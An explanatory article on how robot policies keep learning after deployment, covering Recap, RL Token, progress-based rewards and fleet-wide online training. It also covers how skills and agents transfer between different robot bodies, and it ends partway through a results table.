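# Robots that keep learning after deployment and carry skills from one body to another

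## What counts as learning, a skill and a change of body

In robot learning, a machine acquires its behaviour from data, such as recorded demonstrations or its own trials, rather than from motions an engineer programmed in advance. Developers have usually trained a controller, tested it, installed it and then left it unchanged. Some robots now keep learning while in use, and the same software increasingly runs on machines of quite different shapes. Understanding these developments requires knowing what changes when a robot learns, and what is transferred when a skill or an agent passes from one machine to another.

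Most of the terms can be explained with one example, a two-armed robot that packs mugs into boxes. Its left arm steadies the box while its right arm reaches for a mug on a shelf, but the right gripper repeatedly closes beside the handle and misses the mug. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar example, an arm that keeps missing the same grasp, because the failure can have several unrelated causes and each needs a different repair.

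### How a policy works and how it learns

A robot's *policy* is the learned controller that turns what the robot senses, and often an instruction, into its next movements. The policy is usually a neural network, and its behaviour depends on the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In notation simplified from *Toward Unified Robot Learning* (Mehta, Hazarika and colleagues, 2026), a policy is π(a | h, c), the probability of each possible action a given the history h of what the robot has sensed and done and a context c, such as the instruction to put the mug in the box. Many recent policies output an *action chunk*, a short sequence of future actions, all at once. The robot may then make several movements based on one look, so if the mug rolls in the meantime, the rest of the chunk can aim at where it used to be.

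Many generalist policies are *vision-language-action models* (VLAs), which are built on a pretrained image-and-text model and turn camera images and an instruction into robot actions. One part of the network encodes the scene and the instruction, and an attached "action head" turns the result into motor commands (Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues, 2026, *A Survey of Robot-Learning Techniques*). Pretraining on web data can help a VLA connect the word "mug" with a kind of mug that appears in none of its robot demonstrations.

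Engineers often obtain a first policy through *imitation learning*. A person steers the robot by remote control through many successful packings, and training adjusts the weights to make the person's actions as probable as possible in the situations where they occurred. It does this by maximising the average of log π(a* | h, c), where a* is the demonstrated action. The recordings cover only the situations the person reached. A skilled operator rarely leaves the gripper two centimetres to the left of the handle, so the policy may have no example of how to recover from there, and a small error can grow into a miss. An *intervention* can supply that example. A person takes over during a *rollout*, which is one recorded attempt at the task, and their correction becomes training data. Training an existing model further on such new data is called *fine-tuning*.

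*Reinforcement learning* uses outcomes instead. The robot tries actions, and a person, a sensor check or a learned success detector gives each attempt a *reward*, for example 1 for a firm hold on the mug and 0 for anything else. Training changes the policy to raise the expected total r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where each r is the reward at one moment and γ is a number, usually a little below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. A single 0 at the end of a long reach gives little indication of which movement caused the failure. Many methods therefore also learn a *value function*, which predicts how much future reward to expect from a given situation. Training can use that prediction to estimate an action's *advantage*, which is how much better the action is than what the policy would typically do at that point.

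Trials on real hardware take time and supervision, cause wear, and require someone to reset the objects between attempts. A *replay buffer* reduces the number of trials needed by storing past experience, including experience from earlier versions of the policy, so that training can reuse it. Online reinforcement learning keeps adding new attempts as the policy improves, whereas offline reinforcement learning uses a fixed set of recordings.

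### Where experience leaves a lasting change

Luo and colleagues classify robot learning by where a change persists after an attempt. The most familiar place is the policy's weights. For example, if a policy never makes the small sideways correction that would bring the gripper onto a handle, interventions and a round of fine-tuning can teach it to do so. The Recap method does roughly this with experience from deployed robots.

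The fault may lie in the robot's *world model*, which predicts what will happen after an action. Suppose it predicts a stable hold wherever the fingers lightly touch the mug. Refitting the model to recorded contacts corrects the prediction, and the robot can then train its policy inside the model without wearing out the gripper. PlayWorld, one of the systems that Luo and colleagues review, began with thirty hours of autonomous robot play. Its success at folding a towel rose from 2 attempts in 20 to 15 in 20 at the best point in training, then fell as training in the model continued. Learned models contain errors, and training inside them can favour actions that work only in the model.

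The robot may also have recovered from the same miss last week but kept no record of how. In that case, the fix can be stored outside the network, as a note, a saved recovery routine or a program that the robot can call next time. A system called Zetta, so far in simulation, builds up checks and recoveries in code around a policy whose weights never change. A store of such tested programs or written instructions is called a *skill library*.

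The deepest change is to the learning procedure, which determines which attempts to collect, how to judge them and how to turn them into updates. If the mug robot's engineers keep fine-tuning on the wrong failures, more of the same training will not help. Eureka, a system from 2024, has a language model write the reward function as code, read a summary of the training results and revise the code. Jena and colleagues report that its rewards outperformed those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks. ENPIRE lets coding agents modify the training software in response to experiments on real robots.

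Luo and colleagues give a separate comparison for each of these achievements, which are easy to confuse. Write J(L) for the success score of a learner L under a common test. The robot behaves better if the revised learner L′ satisfies J(L′) > J(L). Showing that a saved program or dataset helps *later* learning requires training two otherwise identical learners, one with it and one without, and comparing their scores. A new training procedure is tested in the same way, by using the old and new procedures to teach matched learners. Recursive self-improvement, in which a system uses what it has gained to get better at improving itself, would require further evidence, and none of the physical studies in the survey has isolated such a gain.

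A retained change is not always worth having. The mug robot could spend its nights collecting data on grasps it already makes well, or depend on a correction that stops working when a technician fits a new gripper. Luo and colleagues cite evidence that more data from autonomous practice often brings modest gains that level off, and sometimes makes performance worse.

### Learning on the robot, retraining elsewhere and adapting on the spot

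A robot can learn from its own trials as they happen, which changes the behaviour of that one machine during operation. HIL-SERL runs reinforcement learning on a physical arm, with a person stepping in to correct it, and a 2026 experiment updated a quadrotor drone's policy in flight.

In central retraining, robots send their rollouts and interventions to a shared store, where training produces a new policy that the operator distributes as an update. Learning While Deploying, another 2026 system, repeatedly updated one generalist policy from a fleet's experience across eight tasks. After an update, a robot that has never failed to grasp a mug can start to reach differently because other robots failed to grasp one. The operator also has a clear opportunity to test each update before distributing it.

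In other cases the robot adjusts without any change to its weights. Rapid Motor Adaptation, a method from 2021, infers present conditions from the robot's recent history and retains nothing afterwards. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (Grid Robotics, 2026) describes a more elaborate case, in which a general-purpose AI model directs the robot. A grasping routine returns a success signal, but the wrist camera shows the cup still on the shelf. The model attributes the miss to a grasp point hidden behind the handle, has the robot look from another side and tries a different grasp.

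Whether that robot learned anything by getting its cup depends on its *harness*, the software that gives a language model tools, runs its programs and stores its memory. Jena and colleagues count something as memory only if the system writes it down at run time, keeps it across tasks and retrieves it later. Scratch notes that are deleted at the end of an attempt don't count, and neither do the model's original weights. An agent with frozen weights can therefore still learn if it keeps usable notes.

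### What people mean by a skill

Jena and colleagues find at least five uses of the word "skill" in the literature. It can mean one of many behaviours inside a single network, selected by an internal code. It can mean a short reusable sub-behaviour, such as reaching, or an executable program. It can also mean a packaged app, or the priced listing under which a shop sells that app. People can inspect, adapt and combine skills written as programs, but only the last two kinds are easy to distribute.

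Unitree, a robot manufacturer, already runs a store called UniStore that offers one-tap motion packages for its G1 and H1 humanoids and its four-legged B2 and Go2. According to Jena and colleagues, every skill in the store is static playback, meaning the robot repeats a stored routine without checking whether its gripper or the object in front of it differs from the original. If a mug stood a little to one side, a grasp replayed this way would miss in the same place every time.

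### What counts as a different body

An *embodiment*, or body, is a particular robot hardware design, including its joints, sensors, grippers or hands, and control interface. The *end effector* is the gripper, hand or tool at the end of the arm. Ai, Christensen and Su (2026) point out in *Intelligence Across Embodiments* that bodies vary over time as well as from robot to robot, since motors wear, sensors drift and technicians recalibrate controllers. The robot arms in *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping* (Levine, Pastor and colleagues, 2016) began with the same hardware settings, but their gripper fingers wore unevenly and their cameras sat at slightly different angles. The mug robot's trouble might also have started with a change to its body, such as a bent finger.

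Dimming the lights changes a robot's conditions, and asking it to pack plates gives it a new task, but neither changes its body because the hardware stays the same. Domae, Shirai and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models*. Fitting an end effector with a different number of fingers does change the body, even if the job is still to lift a cup, because the grasp and the points of contact may have to change.

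### Three meanings of moving between bodies

Sometimes the phrase means that *one model controls many robots*, with the same weights running on all of them, possibly at the same time. CrossFormer, a 2024 policy, learned from 900,000 recorded trajectories on twenty kinds of robot, including arms, wheeled robots, quadrotors and quadrupeds. Jena and colleagues report that it matched specialist policies for each. This doesn't require transferring any particular robot's memories.

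*Carrying one skill to new hardware* is a narrower task. Say the packing firm buys a one-armed robot with a suction cup and wants it to pack mugs too. Much of the knowledge about mugs and boxes can carry over. According to Domae and colleagues, the remaining work is to connect the plan to routines the new robot can run, match the model's outputs to the robot's controller, establish stable contact and arrange for recovery after failure. They sorted 21 systems or groups of methods by the main work that remained, and none fell into the safety and recovery category. They take the empty category as a sign that safety and recovery have been neglected rather than solved.

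*Zero-shot transfer* means performing a task on a body for which the model saw no examples of that task. The difficulty varies widely. The model may have trained on data from the suction robot doing other jobs, so that only using it with mugs is new, or it may never have seen data from that robot at all. Ai and colleagues also distinguish keeping a motion from finding a new strategy. A robot that moves fast enough can unfold a garment by shaking it, but a slower one has to unfold it step by step. Similarly, exactly copying the old gripper's path to the mug's handle could be useless for a robot with a suction cup.

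How much of what a robot has learned carries over to another body depends on the level of control. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* describes the layer that keeps balance and drives the joints as specific to one body, and skills as dependent on the actions and observations available to that body. A strategy such as looking in the drawer before the cabinet may still work on a new robot, as long as that robot can open both.

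In *agent migration*, an agent moves from one body to another with its memory, identity and permissions. *Governable Individuals* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the model, which anyone can version and replace, from the individual, a particular robot with its own history and authority. The paper describes an individual's weights as drifting slowly, its memories of events as turning over quickly, and its skill library as growing in jumps. An operator may also copy an agent instead of moving it, which leaves two machines with the same past.

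The idea of moving an agent from one body to another is older than current robots. *Migratable AI* (2020) traces it to a tour guide by Imai and colleagues that could move from a mobile device into a physical robot. Researchers call such a move re-embodiment, one of four arrangements listed in *Conversing with Objects toward Fluid Human and Artificial Identities during Life Transitions* (2026). The others are one identity per body, one identity in many bodies, and several identities in one body. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) lists migration among the disruptions an agent may face while living alongside a person for years, along with model updates, memory compression and repairs.

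The packing firm could make these three kinds of move separately. For example, it could install the old robot's policy but not its memory on the new robot, or transfer the memory to a machine that runs a different model.

### A short history, 1995 to 2023

Research on robots that reuse what they have learned goes back at least to the 1990s. In *Lifelong Robot Learning*, Thrun and Mitchell (1995) argued that a robot facing many tasks over its lifetime should carry knowledge from one to the next so that it needs fewer real-world trials. They tested two methods on a HERO-2000 mobile robot, with indoor navigation and a simple find-and-fetch task. The RoboEarth project, described in *A World Wide Web for Robots* (Waibel, Beetz and colleagues, 2011), extended the idea to many robots through a shared online database. In one demonstration, two types of robot with different wheels and software took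 turns in a maze, each downloading a common table of learned values and uploading an improved one, until all of them took the shortest path. This worked because engineers had given both types the same four one-metre moves. In another demonstration, a sensitive arm learned how a cupboard door swings, and a second robot with poorer sensing downloaded the result and opened the door.

Levine and colleagues collected more than 800,000 grasp attempts in two months, using 6 to 14 arms at a time, and the robots scored their own successes. *Open X-Embodiment* (O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues, 2023) then pooled 60 datasets from 34 laboratories, covering over a million trajectories from 22 robot bodies, and trained shared policies on data from nine kinds of arm. One of these policies, RT-1-X, beat the original method in four of five settings with little data, but it did not overtake the version trained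 for the specific robot where data was plentiful, as the survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes. All the arms used the same seven-number action format: three numbers for position, three for rotation and one for the gripper. However, the project did not align the robots' coordinate frames or control schemes, so the same seven numbers could move two arms very differently.

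## Improving one robot policy from trials and corrections

### Why imitation levels off

A policy trained only on demonstrations tends to become fairly good at a task and then stop improving. The 2026 Stanford lecture *RL for Robot Foundation Models* puts the usual plateau for VLAs at around 80% success, whereas a robot working unsupervised often needs more than 99%.

Some of the shortfall comes from small error rates compounding over many movements. If packing a mug takes twenty movements and the policy gets each one right 99% of the time, with no ability to recover, it completes only about 82% of attempts. Mistakes also make further mistakes more likely. *π∗0.6* (2025), the robotics company Physical Intelligence's account of its own method, explains that each small error takes the robot further from anything its demonstrations covered, so the next error is often bigger.

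Collecting more demonstrations can help surprisingly little. In *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025) trained two policies to push blocks around a table with real robot arms, one on 20% of a large set of demonstrations and the other on 80%. Both succeeded in about 62–63% of attempts. Imitation also limits speed, because the policy copies the pauses and second tries of the person steering the robot by remote control.

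The robot's own rollouts contain the situations that the demonstrations lack. But a policy trained only to copy its own rollouts would learn to repeat its mistakes, so training also needs a signal about which actions were good. A person can provide this signal by showing the right action, or the robot can get it from the outcome of the attempt.

### Corrections from a person

The standard method for learning from corrections is DAgger, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011. The robot runs its current policy, and an expert supplies the right action for the situations it reaches. A new policy is then trained on these examples and the original demonstrations, and the process repeats. In HG-DAgger, a "human-gated" version from 2019, the expert watches the robot and decides when to take over.

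Corrections work best on obvious mistakes. Their quality varies because the operator has to notice the problem in time, and taking over halfway through a movement is disruptive. Corrections also do little to make the robot faster. In T-shirt folding experiments, researchers at Physical Intelligence found it hard to give useful corrections once the robot was nearly as fast as the person correcting it.

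### Recap: learning from good and bad attempts

Recap, a method Physical Intelligence released in November 2025, combines demonstrations, corrections and the robot's own trials. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and the VLA trained with it. A revised version, *π∗0.6* (2026), appeared at the Robotics: Science and Systems conference in July 2026.

The developers first train two networks, the VLA and a smaller value function, on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations covering many tasks and several kinds of robot. The value function estimates how far the robot is from finishing its task. The developers then fine-tune the VLA on demonstrations of one target task, such as making espresso, until it can produce useful attempts.

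Next, the robots try the task. A person marks each attempt as a success or a failure, and in some attempts an operator takes over to correct a mistake. The success label is the only judgement that the reward requires. Every time step costs 1 point, a successful final step costs nothing, and a failed final step costs a large penalty C:

rₜ = −1 for an ordinary step, 0 for a successful last step, −C for a failed last step.

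With these rewards, the value function's prediction V(o) for an observation o is roughly minus the number of remaining steps if the attempt succeeds. A value of −400 means the robot should need about 400 more steps, or eight seconds at the 50 steps per second used here. Failed attempts pull the prediction much lower. The network predicts a distribution over 201 possible values, takes its mean, and rescales the result by task length so that short and long tasks are comparable.

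The value function helps identify which action caused a failure. Physical Intelligence gives the example of a portafilter, the handled basket that locks into an espresso machine. If the robot picks it up at a bad angle, the problem appears only later, when the portafilter won't go in. A good value function's estimate drops at the moment of the bad grasp, because attempts with similar grasps have tended to go badly.

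Recap measures this change as the advantage of an action. During training on a target task, it looks 50 steps ahead, which is one second:

A = (rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + rₜ₊₄₉) + V(oₜ₊₅₀) − V(oₜ).

Suppose the mug robot is reaching for the shelf and V(oₜ) = −400. Unless the attempt ends within the next second, the rewards over that second add up to −50, and the advantage then depends on where the robot ends up. The numbers are invented, and the last column assumes a threshold of +10 for calling an action good.

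| What happens in the next second | V(oₜ₊₅₀) | Advantage | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gripper closes firmly on the handle | −300 | −50 − 300 + 400 = +50 | Positive |
| The arm approaches at its usual pace | −350 | −50 − 350 + 400 = 0 | Negative |
| The gripper knocks the mug over | −600 | −50 − 600 + 400 = −250 | Negative |

The first action gained 100 steps' worth of progress in 50 steps. The second wasn't a mistake, but it was no better than usual, so it gets the negative label too. Amin and colleagues set the threshold separately for each task, usually so that about 40% of the robot's own attempts counted as positive. For T-shirts and shorts, where the policy was already reliable but slow, they labelled only about 10% positive, which favoured the fastest behaviour.

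Actions a person takes during an intervention get the positive label whatever the value function predicts. This treats the operator as an expert, as DAgger does, though Amin and colleagues acknowledge that operators don't always act optimally.

### How the label changes the policy

Recap uses these labels to train the VLA on both good and bad actions, rather than discarding the bad ones. During training, the VLA receives the words "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" as an extra input and learns to reproduce the action that followed. When the robot is working, the input is always "Advantage: positive", so the policy produces the kind of behaviour associated with better results.

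With c for the instruction and I for the advantage label, training minimises the average of

−log π(a | o, c) − α log π(a | I, o, c),

where α sets the weight of the second term. The first term teaches the policy what actions occur in the data overall, and the second teaches it what actions occur with each label. The developers get the same effect by leaving the label out of 30% of training examples.

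There is a mathematical reason to expect an improvement. Let π_ref be the mixture of people and earlier policies that produced the data. The improved policy has the form

π̂(a | o, c) ∝ π_ref(a | o, c) × [π_ref(a | I, o, c) / π_ref(a | o, c)]^β,

where I is now the positive label. The ratio in brackets is large for actions that are more common among good examples than in the data as a whole. When β = 1, the formula reduces to π_ref(a | I, o, c), which is what the VLA produces when given the positive label. In theory this policy does at least as well as π_ref, provided that the advantages are right and the network learns the distributions accurately. Values of β above 1 push harder towards the good actions, but high values can make the robot's movements too aggressive.

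After each round, the developers add the new attempts to the task's data and retrain both networks. They start from the pretrained versions rather than the previous round's, because this reduced drift over several rounds. Retraining took about 200 hours of computing on an H100, a high-end AI chip, though runs ranged from 20 to 520 hours. The robot doesn't need the value function while working, so the policy runs as fast as before.

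### What Recap achieved

Amin and colleagues tested the method on folding laundry, making espresso and assembling cardboard boxes for a factory. The time limit was 200 seconds for a T-shirt or pair of shorts, 200 for a double espresso, 500 for the harder laundry and 600 for a box. Human raters judged whether each attempt succeeded. Besides success rate, the main measure was throughput, the number of successes per hour, which depends on both reliability and speed.

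Recap more than doubled throughput on espresso and the harder laundry task, and roughly halved their failure rates, compared with the same model fine-tuned only on demonstrations of the task. Final success rates were above 90% on every task except the harder laundry. That task covered eleven types of clothing but was scored on button-up shirts, one of the most difficult types.

The amount of new data was modest. For T-shirts and shorts, each round used 300 attempts on four robots, at most about 17 robot-hours, with no corrections. Success passed 90% after the first round, and throughput rose by 50% over two rounds. Espresso took a single round of 414 autonomous attempts and 429 with corrections. Box assembly used 600 autonomous attempts and 360 with interventions per round. Its throughput fell after the first round and then doubled in the second, so a single update can make a policy slower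 even if the method eventually works.

A more specific test tried to fix a robot's habit of folding shirts with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, the policy folded the shirt correctly 97% of the time. Amin and colleagues attribute this to data from the robot's autonomous attempts alone, but an appendix to the 2025 version also lists 658 episodes with corrections for the same experiment. The result is good evidence that Recap can remove a particular fault, but weaker evidence that it can do so without human help.

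The comparison with other learning methods is more controlled because they all used the same robot data. On T-shirts and shorts, Recap had much higher throughput than two established alternatives: PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, and a method that gave greater weight to high-advantage examples during imitation. In the 2026 version, the full method also did better than a policy trained on demonstrations and corrections alone, so the robot's autonomous attempts improved the policy beyond what the corrections achieved.

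In long runs, one trained robot made espresso for 13 hours, another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours, and a third assembled and labelled 59 boxes for packing chocolates. These runs show endurance, but the measured gains come from tests in the same settings where the developers had collected the training data.

People still label the outcomes, reset the scene between attempts and take over when the robot gets into trouble. The robot has no deliberate way to look for new strategies, so it depends on random variation in its behaviour and on what operators show it. Recap learns in batches, pausing to retrain, and produces a separate specialist policy for each task. Learning While Deploying and Collective Experience Learning instead update a policy shared by a whole fleet.

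### RL Token: practising the hardest few seconds

A robot may pick up a screwdriver easily but fail to fit its tip into a tiny screw. Retraining the whole VLA is a slow way to fix a problem confined to a few seconds of the task. *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026) instead leaves the large model unchanged during practice and trains a much smaller policy to handle the difficult part.

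The developers first collect one to ten hours of demonstrations and fine-tune the VLA on the task. They also train one network to compress the VLA's internal representation of the scene into a single short vector, the "RL token", and a second network to reconstruct the representation from that vector. This forces the vector to retain as much of the information as possible. They then freeze the VLA and the compression network.

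Practice trains two small networks, an *actor* that chooses actions and a *critic* that scores them. For three of the four tasks, each network had two layers of 256 units. Both networks receive the state x, which consists of the RL token and the robot's joint or gripper positions. The actor also receives the VLA's proposed action chunk, ã, and outputs an edited chunk, a. Each edited chunk contains ten actions and lasts a fifth of a second.

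The critic learns to predict future reward, which is 1 when a person signals success and 0 otherwise. Its training target is

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ⁹r₁₀ + γ¹⁰Q(x′, a′),

meaning the reward received during the chunk plus the critic's own discounted estimate for the next state and chunk. This lets information about success spread backwards through the attempt. The difficult stage lasts 5 to 20 seconds, or 250 to 1,000 control steps, but in chunks of ten it contains only 25 to 100 decisions. That makes it much easier to learn which decisions mattered.

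The actor is trained to minimise

−Q(x, a) + β‖a − ã‖².

The first part favours actions that the critic scores highly, and the second penalises large departures from the VLA's proposal (β here is a different setting from the one in Recap). Practice therefore starts from movements that are already reasonable. The actor could learn just to copy the VLA, so training hides the proposal half the time. When an operator intervenes, the replay buffer stores the operator's action in place of the proposal, and the actor learns to stay close to that action.

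The experiments covered driving a small screw, fastening a zip tie, plugging in an Ethernet cable and plugging in a charger. Practice took 400 to 1,000 attempts per task and produced 15 minutes to five hours of robot data, excluding resets and other delays. On the hardest stage of the screw task, the success rate rose from 20% to 65%. The VLA was already reliable with the Ethernet cable and the charger, and practice mainly made it faster at those tasks, up to three times faster on the difficult stage.

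The policy learned the Ethernet task in two hours total, including 15 minutes of robot data. According to Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026), the median attempt after training took 66 time steps, about 1.3 seconds, compared with 228 steps for the original VLA and 146 for people operating the robot by remote control. Half of the new policy's attempts were faster than every human demonstration. The VLA often approached the socket, backed away and tried again, while the new policy pushed the connector in with one fluid movement. If it missed, it pressed and wiggled the connector into place. No demonstration contained that wiggle, so the policy must have found it through practice.

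Xu and colleagues also used DAgger to fine-tune the VLA on the corrections from the Ethernet experiment. The fine-tuned VLA succeeded about as often as RL Token but gained much less speed. HIL-SERL, which trains a small policy without using a VLA's representation, failed to learn the task. The setup was hard for HIL-SERL because the robot ran at 50 steps per second, instead of the 10 in the original HIL-SERL system, and had no limits on where the arm could explore.

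Most of these results come from tests that began just before the difficult stage. When the robot performed the whole screw or zip-tie task, RL Token still helped, but overall success was lower because the VLA sometimes made mistakes while picking up or positioning the parts. The small policy is trained only for the last few seconds of the task and can't correct all of those mistakes.

RL Token needs considerable attention from an operator, who judges each attempt, may intervene, and decides when to switch from the VLA to the small policy. Developers can later train the VLA to make the switch itself, using the operator's choices as examples. Stanford's lecture describes a related method, EXPO-FT, that also edits a VLA's actions and needed an average of 19 minutes of experience per task. The lecture calls such add-ons unsatisfying compared with running reinforcement learning directly on the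 VLA's weights, but that has so far been too demanding to do efficiently while a robot is practising.

### Using the steps remaining as a reward

Recap and RL Token both rely on a person to say whether an attempt succeeded. Ghasemipour and colleagues remove this need by having the model estimate its own progress. They fine-tune a pretrained image-and-text model on demonstrations to predict both the action the person took and the number of steps left before the person reached the goal. The number of steps left can be counted from the recordings, so nobody has to label them.

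Let d(o, g) be the predicted number of steps from observation o to goal g. The reward for an action is the reduction in that number:

rₜ = d(oₜ, g) − d(oₜ₊₁, g).

The robot earns 3 points if the predicted number of steps left falls from 40 to 37, and loses 38 if it drops a peg and the prediction jumps from 12 to 50. The prediction, d(o, g), is also used to detect success, and the attempt ends when d(o, g) falls to a very small number s. This proved more reliable than training the model to classify directly whether the task was complete.

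The policy then practises, and training raises the probability of actions followed by high total reward. Later rewards count for less, so an action's score depends mainly on roughly the next ten steps. A frozen copy of the model makes the predictions, so practice doesn't change how the policy is scored. Recap's value function also estimates the time remaining, but a person's verdict on each attempt still determines Recap's reward.

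On the real block-pushing robots, practice raised success from 62–63% to 87–88%. It took around 20 hours per experiment and added only about 3% to the number of relevant episodes in the full demonstration set. The policy trained on 20% of the demonstrations and then improved through practice did far better than the one trained on 80% without practice.

The method also worked on an object the robot had not trained with. The researchers replaced the blocks with an artificial banana, which tends to spin when pushed in the wrong place. After about eight hours of practice on two robots, success rose from 63% to 85%, and the policy had learned to push the banana at its middle or its tips. Joint pretraining on images and text seems to matter a great deal, since policies in simulated block-pushing improved much less when the judge had not had it.

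One person could supervise three or four block-pushing robots at once, whereas learning from remote-control demonstrations needs one operator per robot. The supervisor reshuffled the blocks every few minutes, put back any that fell off the table, and could stop an attempt if a robot got into a bad position, but did not label which attempts succeeded.

So far, the evidence on real hardware comes from pushing objects across a flat surface, where a camera can see the result. In a simulated task of inserting a peg into a socket, the cameras could not show whether the peg was fully in, so the researchers had to add a success signal from the simulator. The system that judges success may also misclassify kinds of failure that were absent from the demonstrations, and the policy then trains on those errors. Ghasemipour and colleagues found that success could decline if practice continued after performance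 had peaked, so someone still has to test the policy independently and decide when to stop.

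## Training a shared policy across a working fleet

Most methods in the previous section improve one policy for one task, using a few robots. A robot working alone takes a long time to encounter rare problems, and its policy can overfit to its own cameras, table and operator. Fleet learning pools the rollouts of many robots to train a single policy that all of them run.

### How the loop works

*SOP* (Pan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic arrangement. Its system, Scalable Online Post-training, connected ten two-armed AgiBot robots to a central learner, a training program running in the cloud. Each robot runs the latest policy, records the whole attempt, including any interventions, and uploads the recording to a shared replay buffer when the attempt ends. The learner continually adjusts the policy's weights using examples from this buffer and from a fixed set of older demonstrations.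 Every 25 training steps, it publishes a new version to the whole fleet, so any fault in that version also reaches every robot. The robots install updates only between attempts, so that no recording mixes two versions of the policy.

The robots and the learner don't wait for each other. *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the delays in a later AgiBot system of the same name, measured over an eight-hour run with 16 robots. A finished rollout took a median of 41 seconds to reach the learner, and a new policy took a median of 38 seconds to reach a robot.

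When several tasks share one policy, the learner has to decide how much to practise each. Pan and colleagues give every task an equal share of the training examples. Within a task, the share that comes from new fleet experience is

exp(α·l_new) / [exp(α·l_new) + exp(l_old)],

where l_new and l_old are the policy's average training losses on new experience and old demonstrations over the last 200 training steps. The setting α is above 1, which favours new experience. The share rises when the policy fits new experience badly, but it always stays between 20% and 80%, so the demonstrations never drop out.

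The loop works with different learning methods. With human corrections in the style of HG-DAgger, three hours of practice produced one policy that succeeded in 94% of grocery-restocking attempts, 96% of laundry-folding attempts and 98% of box-assembly attempts. Recap did worse in the same loop, especially on groceries. Pan and colleagues think this is because a value function has trouble covering so many different products.

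When restocking groceries, one robot took 173.6 minutes to reach 80% success, two took 126.5 minutes and four took 71.7. Four robots were 2.4 times as fast as one, but used about 287 minutes of robot time in total, compared with 174 for one robot. Success after three hours rose from 80.5% with one robot to 92.5% with four.

Practice also improved success far more than extra demonstrations did. For a policy pretrained on half the usual data, three hours of practice in the loop raised success from 57.1% to 80.0%, while another 80 hours of demonstrations raised it from 57.6% to 61.2%.

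### Learning While Deploying: one policy for eight tasks

Learning While Deploying uses a similar loop but trains the policy on the outcomes of attempts as well as on corrections. Four of its 16 robots restocked groceries in four settings, such as a freezer with a door. The other 12 were split evenly among four longer tasks: brewing Gongfu tea, making fruit juice, mixing a cocktail and packing shoes. These tasks usually took three to five minutes, and the policy received only a short instruction such as "Make Tea".

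Before this practice, Wang and colleagues trained the system on 652.5 hours of existing recordings. About half were demonstrations. The rest came from earlier policies, which sometimes failed, and from 187.9 hours of "play", in which a person deliberately explored ways the tasks could go wrong. Failures made up roughly a third of the total. The researchers first trained the policy to imitate the demonstrations and kept a frozen copy of this version as a reference. They then used all the recordings to train the policy and two models that judge actions.

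The first of these models is a critic, Q(s, a), which scores action chunk a in situation s as RL Token's critic does. The reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, and the discount γ is 0.9999 per time step. At 30 steps per second, a success four minutes away is worth about 0.49, so finishing sooner scores slightly higher.

The second is a value model. Recap's value function predicts a distribution too, but uses only its mean. Here the model learns how the critic's scores are distributed across the actions recorded in similar situations, using 201 possible values from −0.1 to 1.1. Training then takes a high point in that distribution, which it uses to set the critic's target:

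y = r + γ³⁰ × Quantile_τ[V(s′)].

Here, r is the reward during the current chunk of 30 actions, s′ is the situation afterwards, and V(s′) is the distribution of scores for that situation. The τ-quantile is the lowest score that has at least a fraction τ of the distribution at or below it.

As an invented example, suppose the robot has just put a teapot down at an awkward angle. Seven in ten of the recorded actions from there score 0.2 because the pot slips, while three in ten score 0.9 because the gripper regrasps the handle. The average is 0.41, which makes the situation look poor even though the recordings contain a good recovery. With τ = 0.8, the quantile is 0.9. The quantile considers only recorded actions, whereas taking the best score over every possible action would be riskier because the critic might overrate one that no robot has tried.

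The system also adjusts τ according to how uncertain the value model is:

τ = τ_base − 0.3H,

within fixed limits. H is 0 when the model puts all its probability on one value and 1 when it spreads it evenly over all of them. During fleet practice τ_base is 0.9. The teapot distribution is concentrated on two values, so H is about 0.12 and τ about 0.87, which still selects the good score. A widely spread distribution would lower τ and make the target more cautious.

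A reward that arrives only after several minutes takes a long time to affect the scores of early actions. During the initial training on recordings, the targets for the long tasks therefore covered ten chunks (ten seconds) instead of one. They went back to one chunk during fleet practice because longer spans would often have mixed the policy's actions with an operator's, and the result wouldn't have reflected either alone.

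### How the critic changes the policy

The robots use a *flow-based* policy. It starts with random numbers and turns them into an action chunk in several small steps, each following a learned direction. Let a⁰ be the random starting point and a¹ a demonstrated chunk. Training mixes them as

aʷ = (1 − w)a⁰ + wa¹

for values of w between 0 and 1, and teaches the network to predict the direction a¹ − a⁰ from each mixture.

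The aim of the update is a policy of the form

π*(a | s) ∝ π_ref(a | s) × exp[Q(s, a)/λ],

where π_ref is the frozen reference policy. Actions become more probable when the critic scores them highly, but they still have to be reasonably likely under the reference. A smaller λ gives the critic more influence.

The critic can also supply a gradient, which is the small change to an action chunk that would raise its score fastest. Passing that gradient back through every generation step is slow and numerically unstable. Wang and colleagues use a method called Q-learning with Adjoint Matching instead. It generates a chunk with the reference policy, calculates the critic's gradient for the finished chunk, and works backwards to find a correction for each step. The policy then learns to match these targets. If f_ref is the reference policy's direction at a step and g is the correction, the training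 error is smallest when the new direction is

f = f_ref + w(1 − w)g.

At the finished action, g equals the critic's gradient divided by λ.

In *Stable and Efficient Real-World Online VLA Post-Training via Asynchronous Replay-Anchored Policy Improvement*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a single robot's policy to imitate recorded actions, giving more weight to those with a high advantage. They avoid using the critic's gradients because the critic's estimates may be wrong for actions that its data barely cover. Their method requires calculating the probability of each recorded action under the policy, which is difficult when generation takes several steps, so their policy generates each chunk of actions in one step.

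### What the fleet stage added

The 16 robots practised for four hours, producing about 60 robot-hours of data. Roughly half of each training batch came from this new experience and half from the old recordings. Wang and colleagues compared the result with three alternatives that started from the same pretrained VLA.

| Method | Long tasks | All eight tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of demonstrations only | 0.68 | 0.76 |
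| HG-DAgger | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Recap, adapted to several tasks | 0.77 | 0.85 |
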